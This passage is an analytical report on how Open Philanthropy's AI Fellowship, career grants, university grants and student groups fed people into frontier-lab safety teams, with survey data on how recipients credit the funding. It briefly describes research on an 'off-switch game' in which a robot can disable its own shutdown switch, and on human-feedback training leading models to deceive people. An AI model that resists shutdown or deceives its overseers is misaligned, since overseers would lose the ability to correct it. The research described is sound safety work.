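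The counts also depend on the date used. Counting people by their latest known post leaves only Perez in the strict group, since Burns's current job is unknown, and lowers the loose count from four to three. Someone who relied on current staff pages would miss Burns, even though he led one of the better-known projects of OpenAI's Superalignment team.

The 2022 class could raise the program's overall share the most because it is the largest and had the most members interested in alignment. The 2019 class, which includes Aidan Gomez, showed much less interest in alignment and could lower it.

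## What did individual career grants pay for, and where did recipients go?

Career grants were open to a much wider range of people than the AI Fellowship was, from undergraduates to professors on sabbatical. The grants are also harder to trace, because Open Philanthropy published only a combined total for most of them. The four recipients whom Coefficient Giving has since profiled went to a government institute, nonprofits and a university. As far as their profiles show, none went to a frontier lab.

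### From scholarships to career changes

Open Philanthropy paid for individual study before it had a standing program. In 2018 it awarded about $159,000 over two years to two AI researchers for their degrees, as part of an effort to build up technical AI safety. In March 2020 it gave $593,540 to people exploring careers in AI policy, according to its *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers*.

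The early-career funding program began the same year. Open Philanthropy first described it as mainly a way to pay for graduate study, and only people early in their careers could apply. It later opened the program to people at any career stage and renamed it career development and transition funding, probably by September 2023. The new description covered unpaid internships, independent study, postdocs, professional certificates and time to explore a new field. Open Philanthropy had already been funding such things, so the change partly just updated the description. It still expected degrees to account for a large share of the grants.

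The program has always covered more than AI, and it absorbed a separate scholarship for people going into biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* gives nine examples of people the program would consider, only four of whom are explicitly moving towards work on AI risk. These include a recent physics PhD who wants six months to learn machine learning and try some interpretability projects, and a former senior engineer at an AI company who wants six months to look into safety careers. Such an engineer may be moving away from a lab, at least for a while.

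In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that for several weeks it would assess applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety courses and makes its own career transition grants. Coefficient Giving kept the final decision. Because it also funds BlueDot, assessing applications jointly should help it avoid paying twice for the same person.

### The published totals

In February 2021 the program committed about $1,766,373 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*. A year later Open Philanthropy committed about $4,830,145, 2.7 times as much, also over two years. Both figures are estimates, like the AI Fellowship amounts.

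The later record is less clear. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* gives a total of $7,486,651 for 2022 to 2025, as of June 2025. Two months earlier, Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* had put the total for 2022 to 2024 at $6,725,013. These totals may include some of the money announced in February 2022, so adding them to it could count the same grants twice. Without the February 2022 figure, the program's commitments came to at least $9.25 million by mid-2025. That is slightly more than the whole AI Fellowship cost, but the career grants also covered biosecurity and other subjects.

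None of these totals comes with a number of recipients, and grant sizes could vary widely. Open Philanthropy gave Jennifer Dodd $19,200 for four months of self-study in machine learning. The 2021 total would have paid for about 92 grants of that size, or about eight as large as the average AI fellow's award. The actual number was probably well below 92, since the program mostly paid for degrees at the time. Without the actual number, nobody outside the organization can work out what share of recipients joined labs, even with a complete list of those who did.

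### The Century Fellowship

Open Philanthropy also offered a more generous award to fewer people. Its *The Century Fellowship* describes a two-year award of at least $100,000 a year, plus $10,000 a year for personal development. Fellows could also get seed money to start an organization with up to five collaborators. Assessors mainly judged the candidate rather than the plan, which they expected to change.

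The 2022 cohort had eight fellows and cost $1,889,027, according to Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort*. Another program, the Atlas Fellowship, paid for one of the eight, so the other seven received an average of about $270,000.

None of the eight biographies mentions a job at a frontier lab. Hjalmar Wijk came closest, leaving a doctorate at Oxford for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, where he led work on which AI capabilities pose the greatest risks. Joshua Clymer had taken leave from a mathematics degree at Columbia to start AI safety research. Five others were finding, training or organizing other people, or planned to. The biographies describe what recipients were doing around the time of the fellowship, so some may have joined labs since.

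Open Philanthropy stopped taking applications in September 2023. It had come to think that shorter grants, or grants tied to a specific activity, made more sense in almost every case, and career grants already worked that way.

### What an applicant has to show

Coefficient Giving asks career grant applicants for a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a short budget, a CV and any academic transcripts, and sometimes holds a brief video interview. It aims to answer within six weeks, compared with about six months for the AI Fellowship. Applicants don't compete for a fixed number of grants.

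The funder looks for people who have "deeply engaged" with questions about global catastrophic risks or the long-term future and who have the skills to make a substantial contribution. Applicants must explain how the activity would help them enter a particular career and how that career could reduce the risks. The plan can be unlikely to succeed, as long as they have thought it through.

Applicants also need to show that the money would make a difference, either because they can't find enough funding elsewhere or because the funding they have comes with serious restrictions, such as a heavy teaching load or a fixed research topic. The funder may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support from another source. Recipients must report any other income during the grant, and the funder may reduce the amount in response. The AI Fellowship's rules on outside funding were less strict.

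This rule makes it more likely that a given grant matters. In an invented example, 100 promising people apply, and 40 of them could do the same thing with someone else's money. Another 30 have no such offer but would take the same job anyway. Without a grant, the last 30 would end up in a different career. Funding all 100 would change the careers of 30% of recipients, while turning down the 40 with other offers would raise that share to half and save 40 grants.

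But the other half would still have reached the same job. The rule applies to the activity, such as a master's degree, and not to the career that follows. Without a grant, a software engineer might live on her savings, study in the evenings, or wait a year and try another funder. She might also get the job without the degree. A grant may give a PhD student with a heavy teaching load more time and a better topic without changing where he works afterwards.

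The preference for people who have thought deeply about these risks also reduces the difference a grant makes, as it did with the 2022 AI fellows, because such people are the most determined to find another way into the field.

### Four recipients

Coefficient Giving profiles four past recipients on the program's page. It presumably chose people whose careers had gone well, so the profiles are weak evidence of how a typical recipient fared.

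| Recipient | Before the grant | What the grant paid for | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandra Souly | Software engineer, Microsoft | Master's in machine learning at University College London, and a summer of preparation | UK AI Security Institute |
| Bryce Cai | Co-founder of a computational biology start-up | Three to six months of career transition | SecureBio |
| Robi Rahman | Chemical engineer, then a master's student in data science | Four months of part-time self-study and internships | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), after Epoch AI |
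| Cecil Abungu | Specialist in constitutional law | A year of research on AI governance, then a PhD at Cambridge | PhD student and researcher on AI governance |

Souly's work is the closest to that of a lab safety team. After her master's, she interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and co-wrote StrongREJECT, a widely used benchmark for jailbreaks. She then joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models before release. She now looks for signs that such models are misaligned and has written a paper with researchers at Anthropic. She might well have gotten a job at a lab with that record.

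Cai planned to spend his grant on introductory projects in interpretability and AI control, which would have been good preparation for working at a lab. He changed his mind when SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, offered him an internship. During the internship, he built a test of how well AI agents can use biology software to design proteins, and SecureBio later hired him full-time. He doesn't work at a lab, but frontier developers use the evaluations he contributes to.

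Rahman's training had less to do with safety. During the grant period he wrote a program to identify endangered animals for a conservation charity and worked on Stanford's 2023 AI Index, an annual report on trends in the field. He then went to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing power, algorithms and investment behind AI, and later to MIRI's technical governance team. Abungu studies law and AI, so he was never a likely recruit for a technical safety team. He received two grants, in early 2020 and late 2021.

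### The missing names

A brief search in October 2026 found no career grant recipient at a frontier lab. This is weak evidence that there are none, because most of the names aren't public. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to name anyone in its announcement of the 2021 total, though it wrote there that recipients reviewed the announcement before publication, so there may once have been a list. It wrote in its announcement of the 2020 policy awards that it would update the page once it knew the full list of recipients. Open Philanthropy also gave $113,372 to unnamed individuals for work and study on AI risk.

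Recipients who now work at labs are probably harder to find than the others. A researcher with several well-known papers has little reason to mention a four-month study grant on her homepage, while someone who stays at nonprofits supported by the same funder is more likely to do so.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported Marius Hobbhahn, has been more open. *April 2023*, the fund's report on 16 months of grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), counted 327 grantees, of whom only 52, about one in six, asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly. Open Philanthropy may have had good reasons to withhold names, since someone planning to leave a job may not want an employer to find out. But it could have published how many people it funded and how many later joined labs without naming them.

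### Speeding up a career or redirecting it

Redirecting a career is usually worth far more than speeding it up, so even a small chance of redirecting someone can matter more. Suppose a $30,000 grant brings someone into safety work six months sooner, so the funder pays $5,000 for each extra month of work. If the same grant instead has a one-in-ten chance of redirecting a 20-year career, it adds 24 months on average, at a cost of $1,250 each.

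If powerful AI is coming soon, a month of safety research now could be worth far more than a month in 15 years, so grants that speed up people's careers look better.

Recipients mostly say the grants sped up their progress. Cai said the grant "took a large weight off [his] back," and he estimates that he would have moved into AI safety several months later without it. Julian Hazell, a former career grant recipient who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that he would probably have found his way into AI governance anyway. He said the grant and a fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, made him useful much faster. He doesn't separate their effects, so it is unclear how much the grant contributed.

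Hazell has worked for the funder since August 2023, according to Coefficient Giving's *Julian Hazell*, so he should be more inclined to exaggerate what the grant did for him. That makes his view that he would probably have entered the field without it more credible.

Abungu said that without the second grant he would probably have had to do other work to pay for his PhD. He would still have been studying law and AI, but would have had less time for that and for his work with ILINA, an African program for AI governance research that Coefficient Giving also funds.

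Souly and Rahman don't give estimates, but according to their profiles, both had decided to change careers before the grant. The turning point for Souly was probably a BlueDot course, and the grant then let her leave Microsoft without worrying about money. Without the grant, she might have stayed there much longer or never left.

Any recipient's estimate of what would have happened without a grant is uncertain. Someone who expects a delay of a few months may run short of money, take an ordinary job and settle into it, so the delay becomes a different career. People may also see their own path as more inevitable than it was. On the other hand, these recipients were talking to an organization that had paid them and planned to publish what they said, which would tempt most people to be generous about how much the grant helped.

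Hobbhahn's account of his Long-Term Future Fund grant falls somewhere between the two. He received $30,103 for nine months of safety research alongside his PhD, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which the same grantmaking team runs. Someone had given him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week of university in 2015, and he had studied machine learning to prepare for safety work. He was already publishing safety research online by the time of the grant, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*.

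So the grant eased his worries about money and stability, but it didn't give him the idea. He doesn't say whether he would otherwise have started a year later or kept postponing it. His testimony also comes from a friendly source. Asya Bergal, who collected it for her essay, acknowledges that she partly cherry-picked the people she quoted. She also chaired the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022, the year he started his grant-funded research.

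The AI Risk Mitigation Fund lists Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn founded in 2023, among the outcomes of the grant. Hobbhahn gives most of the credit to MATS, where he had time to develop a research agenda and met his first colleagues, and said that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" without it. The same grantmaking team had given $300,000 towards the second round of MATS, and Open Philanthropy had funded the program that MATS grew out of. Both funders may therefore have done more for Apollo through MATS than through any personal grant.

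## How did grants to universities lead to lab safety posts?

Open Philanthropy spent far more on universities than on the AI Fellowship or career grants. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley alone received at least $20 million, more than twice the cost of the whole fellowship. At least three people who studied or worked there later joined safety teams at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. But Open Philanthropy chose to fund the centre and its professors rather than these people individually, and it is unclear how much of the money reached them.

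### What the grants paid for

The simplest use of a grant is to pay students. In December 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $1,111,000 over three years so that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of statistics and computer science, could fund students to work on robustness and related topics, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* (2019). The grant equaled about five average AI Fellowship awards, but Steinhardt chose the students. About a year earlier, Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, also at Berkeley, received $1,145,000 for PhD students and summer undergraduates, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* (2018).

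Grants also pay for postdocs, and again the professor usually decides who gets the job. An exception is a $116,072 grant to Northeastern University in September 2023, which paid for Sam Marks to study interpretability in David Bau's lab, according to Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023). This was close to a personal fellowship, since the funder knew whom it was supporting.

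Computing has become a large expense. Steinhardt's lab received $2,587,634 for it in May 2025, more than twice what he received for students in 2019, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025). Students who can only afford to run small models get little practice at the kind of experiment that lab safety teams run, so this grant may help students get hired even though it doesn't pay their stipends.

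In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $1,450,016 for a four-year project by Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, two robotics professors at Berkeley. Each planned to spend about a fifth of their time on it, with help from four graduate students. They would start by studying how a badly specified objective can make a robot misbehave. One aim, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017), was to get top researchers working on safety and so "build a pipeline for young researchers."

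If this works, it could affect many more people than the four students, because once a professor has moved into safety research, later students can work on it too, including those the grant never paid. Open Philanthropy kept supporting Dragan's group, the InterACT Lab. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* (2025) dates the $775,000 gift to February 2025. The lab also received $59,400 from Open Philanthropy through a nonprofit.

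But some grants may not have changed a professor's direction much. Open Philanthropy gave MIT $1,430,000 over three years for Aleksander Madry's research on making models robust to hostile inputs, and gave Carnegie Mellon $330,000 for Zico Kolter's research on the same subject. Many machine learning researchers were already studying it for reasons unrelated to advanced AI, so these grants probably expanded existing work rather than redirecting it.

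### The grants to CHAI

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, launched CHAI in August 2016 with a five-year grant. Open Philanthropy (2016) hoped the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps focus their careers on it. It also wanted to make safety a normal part of machine learning, and thought a well-funded centre at a major university would help.

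Several later grants went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires staff and buys equipment for university researchers.

| Date | Amount | Paid to | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Berkeley | Launching the centre (five years) |
| After August 2016 | $200,000 | Berkeley | Research by graduate students and postdocs (two years) |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | BERI | Machine learning researchers and other support (up to two years) |
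| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | Berkeley | Expanding research and student training (five years) |
| Probably February 2022 | $1,126,160 | BERI | A compute cluster and a part-time administrator |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 | BERI | Interns' stipends, software and computing (two years) |
| Total | $20.04 million | | |

The total is a minimum because Open Philanthropy also supported BERI's work with CHAI in July 2017 and January 2019. The figure for the 2021 renewal comes from Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021), as updated in April 2024.

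Open Philanthropy expected the $200,000 supplement to support graduate students and postdocs, but it did not publish a breakdown of the two large grants, so it is unclear how much of that money went to people in training. Those grants had to cover everything from salaries to events, so dividing $20 million by the number of CHAI's students would greatly overstate the cost of training each one.

At first, Open Philanthropy was by far the centre's largest funder. Russell estimated that CHAI could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year, and the launch grant averaged $1.1 million a year, or between 56% and 74% of that. He had three other sources of funding for himself and his students:

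- about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute
- about $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency
- about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation

Even if he spent all of the first two and half of the third over the same five years, Open Philanthropy's grant would have been 80% of the total. Most of the other money was already committed, so the grant probably made up an even larger share of new spending.

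The share in later years is harder to estimate. The renewal averaged about $2.4 million a year, roughly a third of the $7 million Russell had once hoped to spend annually, but CHAI's actual budget may have been much smaller than he had hoped.

Without Open Philanthropy's first grant, CHAI would probably have started later or smaller, if at all. Russell did not plan to announce the centre without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was strong and the decision was months away.

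CHAI's students might have gone into the same field without the grant. Eight of the 22 alumni whose later posts CHAI lists had started their PhDs at Berkeley by the end of 2016, so Berkeley had almost certainly admitted them before the grant, though the money may have changed what they studied. Two of the eight, Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis, later went to Google DeepMind.

### Where CHAI's people went

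The table sorts the 22 alumni in CHAI's *Our People* by their latest listed post. The alumni include postdocs and staff as well as students, and some entries are several years old.

| Latest listed post | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab safety team | 3 | Rohin Shah, Alex Turner, Sam Toyer |
| Other frontier lab research | 2 | Michael Dennis, Olivia Watkins |
| AI safety organization | 5 | Lawrence Chan, Daniel Filan, Vael Gates, Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks |
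| University | 7 | Erdem Biyik, Jaime Fernandez Fisac, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Caroline Jeanmaire, George Matheos, Karthika Mohan, Dorsa Sadigh |
| Other company | 4 | Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Thanard Kurutach, Smitha Milli, Cody Wild |
| Unknown | 1 | Steven Wang |

So 14% went to a lab safety team and 23% to a frontier lab. The 23% excludes Milli, who works at Meta, and Wild, who works at Google but outside Google DeepMind. Counting both as frontier lab employees would raise that share to 32% and leave the safety team share at 14%.

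CHAI's alumni list leaves out some people, including Scott Emmons, who did his PhD with Russell and is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. CHAI lists him as an affiliate instead. He has studied how training on human feedback can lead a model to deceive people who can't see everything it sees. He may well be a fourth member of a lab safety team, but CHAI doesn't name his team.

The results look less flattering in announcements made when people left. In May 2021, CHAI (2021) announced that Gilbert and Gates were leaving for postdocs at Cornell Tech and Stanford. In September, CHAI (2021) announced five more departures. Two people became assistant professors, one began a master's degree, one joined the self-driving car company Cruise, and Wild joined Google Research. According to Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, the four PhD graduates in the year to May 2023 were Dennis, Gleave and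 two others, one a postdoc at Berkeley and the other a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Of these eleven people, only Dennis went to a frontier lab, and it isn't clear that he joined a safety team.

Watkins and Toyer finished in 2024, and both joined OpenAI. CHAI's students might have become more likely to join labs after ChatGPT made safety more urgent and the labs grew, but two people are too few to show a trend.

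Much of CHAI's early research also prepared people better for a university than for a lab. In 2017, for example, Hadfield-Menell and his advisers analysed an "off-switch game," in which a person wants to turn off a robot that can disable its own switch. They showed that the robot is more likely to allow this if it is uncertain how good its plans are, because it can then take the person's reaching for the switch as evidence that its plan is bad. Work like this helped Hadfield-Menell become a professor at MIT, but it has little in common with running experiments on large language models. In 2023 Russell still described provably safe systems as a major theme of the centre's research.

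### Three routes from CHAI to a safety team

Rohin Shah's career best matches what Open Philanthropy hoped for. He began his PhD in 2014 on program synthesis, or getting computers to write programs. He joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. He finished in 2020 and later joined DeepMind's team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

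Shah had changed his mind before he joined CHAI, so the centre didn't persuade him. But about a year after it opened, it gave him advisers and colleagues who already worked on the subject. In an ordinary computer science department, a student who wanted to change topic that late might have had to wait until after the PhD.

Sam Toyer started in 2018, with Russell as his adviser, and joined OpenAI's model safety team after finishing in 2024. As an undergraduate he had worked on other subjects, such as detecting people's poses in video, so CHAI may have drawn him into safety research. But Russell's concern about AI risk was well known by 2018, and Toyer may already have shared it when he chose Russell as his adviser.

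The centre probably made less difference to Alex Turner's career. He was already interested in alignment when he interned at CHAI as a PhD student at Oregon State University. He returned as a research fellow from 2022 to 2023 and then joined Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team. The fellowship could have given him time, contacts and a stronger record, but he had chosen the field long before.

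Interns' careers are harder to trace because most of their entries on CHAI's website date from the internship. Beth Barnes, who was in the first group in 2017, was a researcher at OpenAI when CHAI wrote her entry, which doesn't name her team. A list of interns who reached labs would include Neel Nanda, who received his job offer from Anthropic after interning at CHAI, but he remembers the internship as "a bit of a mess," according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. It was remote, with an eight-hour time difference, and he wasn't a great fit.

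Neither of them could have benefited from the $500,000 that Open Philanthropy gave specifically for interns, since that grant came after February 2022. If CHAI paid them from Open Philanthropy's money at all, it must have used one of the broader grants.

### Professors who moved

Samuel Bowman, a New York University professor who studies language models, joined Anthropic within months of receiving an Open Philanthropy award. He was one of 24 recipients in an April 2022 round of alignment funding, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). His project aimed to improve human feedback, which developers use to train models to behave as people want.

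Bowman began a long leave from the university that summer and has spent most of it leading a research group at Anthropic on alignment and evaluation. The group also works on the welfare of AI systems, according to MATS's *Sam Bowman*.

His leave began at most five months after the award, so the research it funded is very unlikely to have caused the move. He was probably already discussing the job when Open Philanthropy announced the round, since professors don't usually arrange a long leave in a few weeks. He also had to apply for the funding, so he was interested in alignment before he received it. The award and the job seem to have resulted from the same change in his interests.

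It isn't clear how much of Bowman's group's support came from Open Philanthropy. The April 2022 round totaled $14.5 million, which Open Philanthropy later put at $15.7 million. Using the original total, recipients got at most about $600,000 each on average, but individual awards could have been much larger or smaller. On his homepage, Bowman thanks the National Science Foundation, Google and Open Philanthropy for new money to collect data, so he could probably have done some of this work without the award. He also had $40,000 over three years from Open Philanthropy, through BERI, to develop a dataset and methods for alignment research, which is too little to support even one PhD student for the whole period.

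A professor's move to a lab can reduce the number of people a university trains. Bowman kept advising research at New York University, where he led an Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024, but he stopped accepting new students. Anthropic gained an experienced researcher and his existing students gained a close contact at a frontier lab, but students who wanted to begin a PhD on alignment lost a potential adviser.

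Other professors worked at a lab before they received their grants. Abbeel was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, and received his own grant in November 2018. He was also one of CHAI's original co-investigators, but the centre opened in August 2016, so its grant probably doesn't explain his OpenAI job either.

### Student groups

Open Philanthropy also funded university groups where students discuss AI risk, usually outside their courses. These groups cost much less than a research centre and reach students before they choose a PhD or a job. Respondents to the funder's 2023 survey named these groups more often than any other influence on their careers.

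Gabriel Wu's path shows how such a group can lead to a job at a lab. When he arrived at Harvard, someone gave him *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about risks to humanity's survival. Harvard had no formal AI safety group yet, but seven to ten people met every week in a dining hall to talk about these risks, and Wu joined them. After the interpretability bootcamp and an internship at Redwood Research, he became director of the Harvard AI Safety Team. He later worked with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and applied to several labs. Several people persuaded him to choose OpenAI, where he works on alignment.

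A grant to a professor is unlikely to give a first-year student the encouragement that Wu got from the group. But it is hard to say how much of that encouragement depended on money. The funder supports university groups in general, but it has not said how much Harvard's received or when. Dinners in a dining hall don't require a grant, and students were already meeting before the formal group existed.

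Two other Harvard students in the same essay took different jobs. Adam Kaufman met Redwood's Buck Shlegeris at one of the group's retreats and now works at Redwood. Max Nadeau, who found the AI safety community at Harvard, makes grants at Coefficient Giving. Asya Bergal hand-picked all three as examples, so they don't show what happens to a typical member.

### Counting the same people twice

Many people belong to more than one group among the AI Fellows, the career grant recipients and the members of funded research groups, so adding the three totals would count them more than once. At least six AI Fellows were PhD students at CHAI: Gleave, Hendrycks, Milli, Erik Jenner, Cassidy Laidlaw and Johannes Treutlein. Cynthia Chen, another fellow, had been an intern there.

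Milli received money through a fellowship, a career grant and university funding, so three separate alumni lists would count them three times. They won an AI Fellowship in 2019, studied at CHAI until 2022, and then did a postdoc on an Open Philanthropy early-career grant, according to CHAI. They now study the social effects of AI systems at Meta.

Some overlaps are less obvious. Collin Burns was an AI Fellow and also wrote papers with Steinhardt while Open Philanthropy was funding Steinhardt. Alexandra Souly, who used a career grant to leave Microsoft, worked with Toyer during her internship at CHAI. If she had gone to a lab rather than the UK AI Security Institute, supporters of career grants and supporters of CHAI could both have counted her as a success.

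Some people also went on to receive grants themselves. Hadfield-Menell studied at CHAI and was later listed in the April 2022 round as a professor at MIT. Ruth Fong, a 2018 AI Fellow, was on the same list at Princeton. Both could now support students, and if a student of Hadfield-Menell's joined a lab, that might reasonably count as a result of both his MIT award and the earlier grants to CHAI.

The lab safety posts don't yet overlap much. Ethan Perez and Burns were AI Fellows, Shah, Turner and Toyer came through CHAI, and Bowman received a grant as a professor. That makes six people, or seven with Wu if Open Philanthropy was funding the Harvard group at the time. Emmons might also count.

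Listing each person only once prevents double counting, but it doesn't show how much credit each award deserves. Suppose a PhD student has a fellowship, and her adviser has a safety grant that could also pay her. If either award ended, the other would support her, so she would leave safety research only if both ended. Each award seems to have no effect when judged alone, although together they kept her in the field.

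Laidlaw may have had this kind of spare support, so losing any one source might have changed very little. Besides the AI Fellowship and a place at CHAI, Laidlaw had a graduate fellowship from the US Department of Defense, which could explain why the AI Fellowship didn't start until 2023.

A funder could also count the same researcher twice. If the student needs the fellowship to live on and her adviser's grant to pay for computing, losing either would make her leave the field. Each award then seems to have added one researcher, and a funder that added the two effects together would claim two.

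## How often do people in the field credit this funding?

In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four things had most influenced their careers. Of the 329 respondents, 14 (4%) named Open Philanthropy itself, while 60% named a program or organization that its capacity building team was funding. Neither this survey nor a similar one it ran in 2020 was designed to assess the AI Fellowship, career grants or university research grants, and the published results give only weak evidence about them.

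### The 2020 survey

The first survey ran from September to November 2020. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that its aim was to make better grants by learning what had brought people into work on the long-term future. For most respondents, that work meant advanced AI, biosecurity, or building up effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good.

The survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people they expected to have especially valuable careers. As a rough test, the adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organization to keep the person from being shut out of the field. Candidates also had to know the ideas of effective altruism, or know someone in the community well enough that the questions wouldn't seem strange.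 Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) replied. Each received $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

The group was unusual. According to Open Philanthropy, 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and 39% had a doctorate or were working on one. They were also much more engaged in effective altruism than the people who answered the movement's own survey that year.

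This way of choosing people probably missed many of the AI fellows. The advisers may not have known a general machine learning researcher like Noam Brown, or thought of him as part of their field.

The survey also came too early to show much influence from this funding. Rose thinks most of the influences it recorded date from 2015 to 2018. By the end of 2018 Open Philanthropy had chosen only seven AI fellows, and the early-career funding program did not yet exist.

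### Four ways of asking

The survey measured influence in four ways, according to Open Philanthropy. The first two relied on influences that respondents named unprompted, and the other two used a list of 34 organizations, writings and discussion groups.

- Respondents brainstormed what had increased their expected positive impact since they were teenagers, then picked the four most important items.
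- The analysis also counted everyone who mentioned an influence anywhere in the brainstorming, however small its effect.
- Respondents rated how much each item on the list had helped or hindered them. "Slightly helped" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped me a lot" 10, with matching negative scores for harm.
- Finally, they named the three items on the list that had helped them most.

Open Philanthropy was itself on the list, and it came first or second on the two measures that used the list but 13th or 15th on the two that did not. It suggested that readers should perhaps mostly ignore its high ranking. Respondents may have been crediting it for other listed items that it funded, and it could see who had written each answer.

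More generally, answers to a list are hard to trust because someone asked whether an organization helped them may instead answer whether they like it. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20% had put one organization, writing or group among their top four influences, then ranked a different one above it once they saw the list. But a list can also remind people of help they had forgotten, and money may be easy to forget. Open Philanthropy's true importance to these people could be anywhere between the two sets of rankings.

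The wording of the brainstorming question may also have led respondents to mention grants less often. The survey asked them what had raised their impact above that of peers with similar abilities and backgrounds, and told them to leave out advantages that most of those peers shared. A PhD student whose classmates all had stipends could reasonably have left out a fellowship. The survey then asked whether something else would have had the same effect, which is closer to the counterfactual question, but none of the four measures uses the answers.

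One question covered personal funding, but only hypothetically. It described nine kinds of support, including "scholarships/early financial support," and asked which would have been very useful to the respondent. Open Philanthropy published the results as a chart and reported that 64% of respondents answered. The results could show how many people would have liked more or earlier funding, but not what past grants had done for them.

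### The 2023 survey

Asya Bergal published figures from the second survey in 2026, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Respondents included employees of AI labs, staff at technical, policy and capacity-building organizations, and promising people early in their careers. In one section, they were asked to name the four most important influences on their current career path without choosing from a list. Answers included "my partner" and "inherent curiosity."

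The table shows some of the influences they named most often, along with a few that bear on research funding.

| Influence | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx, effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
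| Writing by the philosopher Peter Singer | 14 | 4% |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 9 | 3% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | 5 | 2% |
| Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky's blog | 5 | 2% |

The shares overlap because each person could name up to four things. Bergal's team sorted the answers by hand into categories that she calls somewhat subjective.

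She thinks the survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022. Open Philanthropy chose its last three classes of AI fellows and made its first early-career grants in those years, so this survey suits the question better than the earlier one. But the published table has no line for the AI Fellowship or career grants, and no separate figures for lab employees.

### What the 4% can mean

Some of the 14 people who named Open Philanthropy may have had a career grant or an AI Fellowship. Others may have been thinking of its research, advice from its staff, or a job there.

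The last of these could matter a lot. Open Philanthropy says that six of the 217 respondents in 2020 worked there or were closely associated with it. The same proportion of the 2023 sample would be about nine people, and if most of them credited Open Philanthropy, they could account for more than half of the 14. OpenAI similarly did well in 2020 on the measures that gave more weight to people with especially promising careers, because its own employees tended to have high weights and to credit the company.

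The share of people who credited a grant could also be higher than 4%, because someone who wrote "my scholarship" or "getting funding for my PhD" may have been counted in another category. The smallest categories in the table have five people, so if that was the cut-off, up to four people could have named the AI Fellowship without it appearing. The Center for Human-Compatible AI isn't listed either, perhaps because its students credited their advisers instead.

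The 4% is also a share of all respondents, but a share of grant recipients would be more useful. If 40 of the 329 respondents had received a grant, and 10 of the 14 had that grant in mind, then a quarter of recipients would have put their grant among their top four influences, which would be impressive. If 200 had received grants, the same 10 people would be only 5% of recipients. Bergal's essay doesn't give the number of recipients, so either could be true.

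The share of lab employees who credited Open Philanthropy is also unknown. If 50 of the respondents worked at labs, between 0 and 14 of them (0% to 28%) could have named it. Two of the people Bergal later interviewed for the essay, Neel Nanda and Gabriel Wu, work at frontier labs. Neither mentioned a personal grant, but the share can't be estimated from two hand-picked people.

Still, it is unlikely that a large part of the field saw these grants as a main reason for being in it. Even if all 14 people meant a grant, and the sorting hid another 14, fewer than one respondent in ten would have put an Open Philanthropy grant in their top four.

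A grant could still have mattered to someone who didn't list it among their top four influences. People usually apply for funding after something else has made them interested in the field. A student might learn about AI risk from a university group, get advice from 80,000 Hours, meet a researcher at a conference, be persuaded by a book, and then use a grant to study machine learning. The first four influences would fill her list, even if she could not have afforded the degree without the grant.

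### Credit for what the money paid for

The 60% figure, about 197 people, looks much better for the funder, and Bergal uses it to argue that capacity building has large effects on careers. But it mostly reflects grants to organizations, such as those that offer career advice or run conferences, so it can't be used as evidence for fellowships or personal grants.

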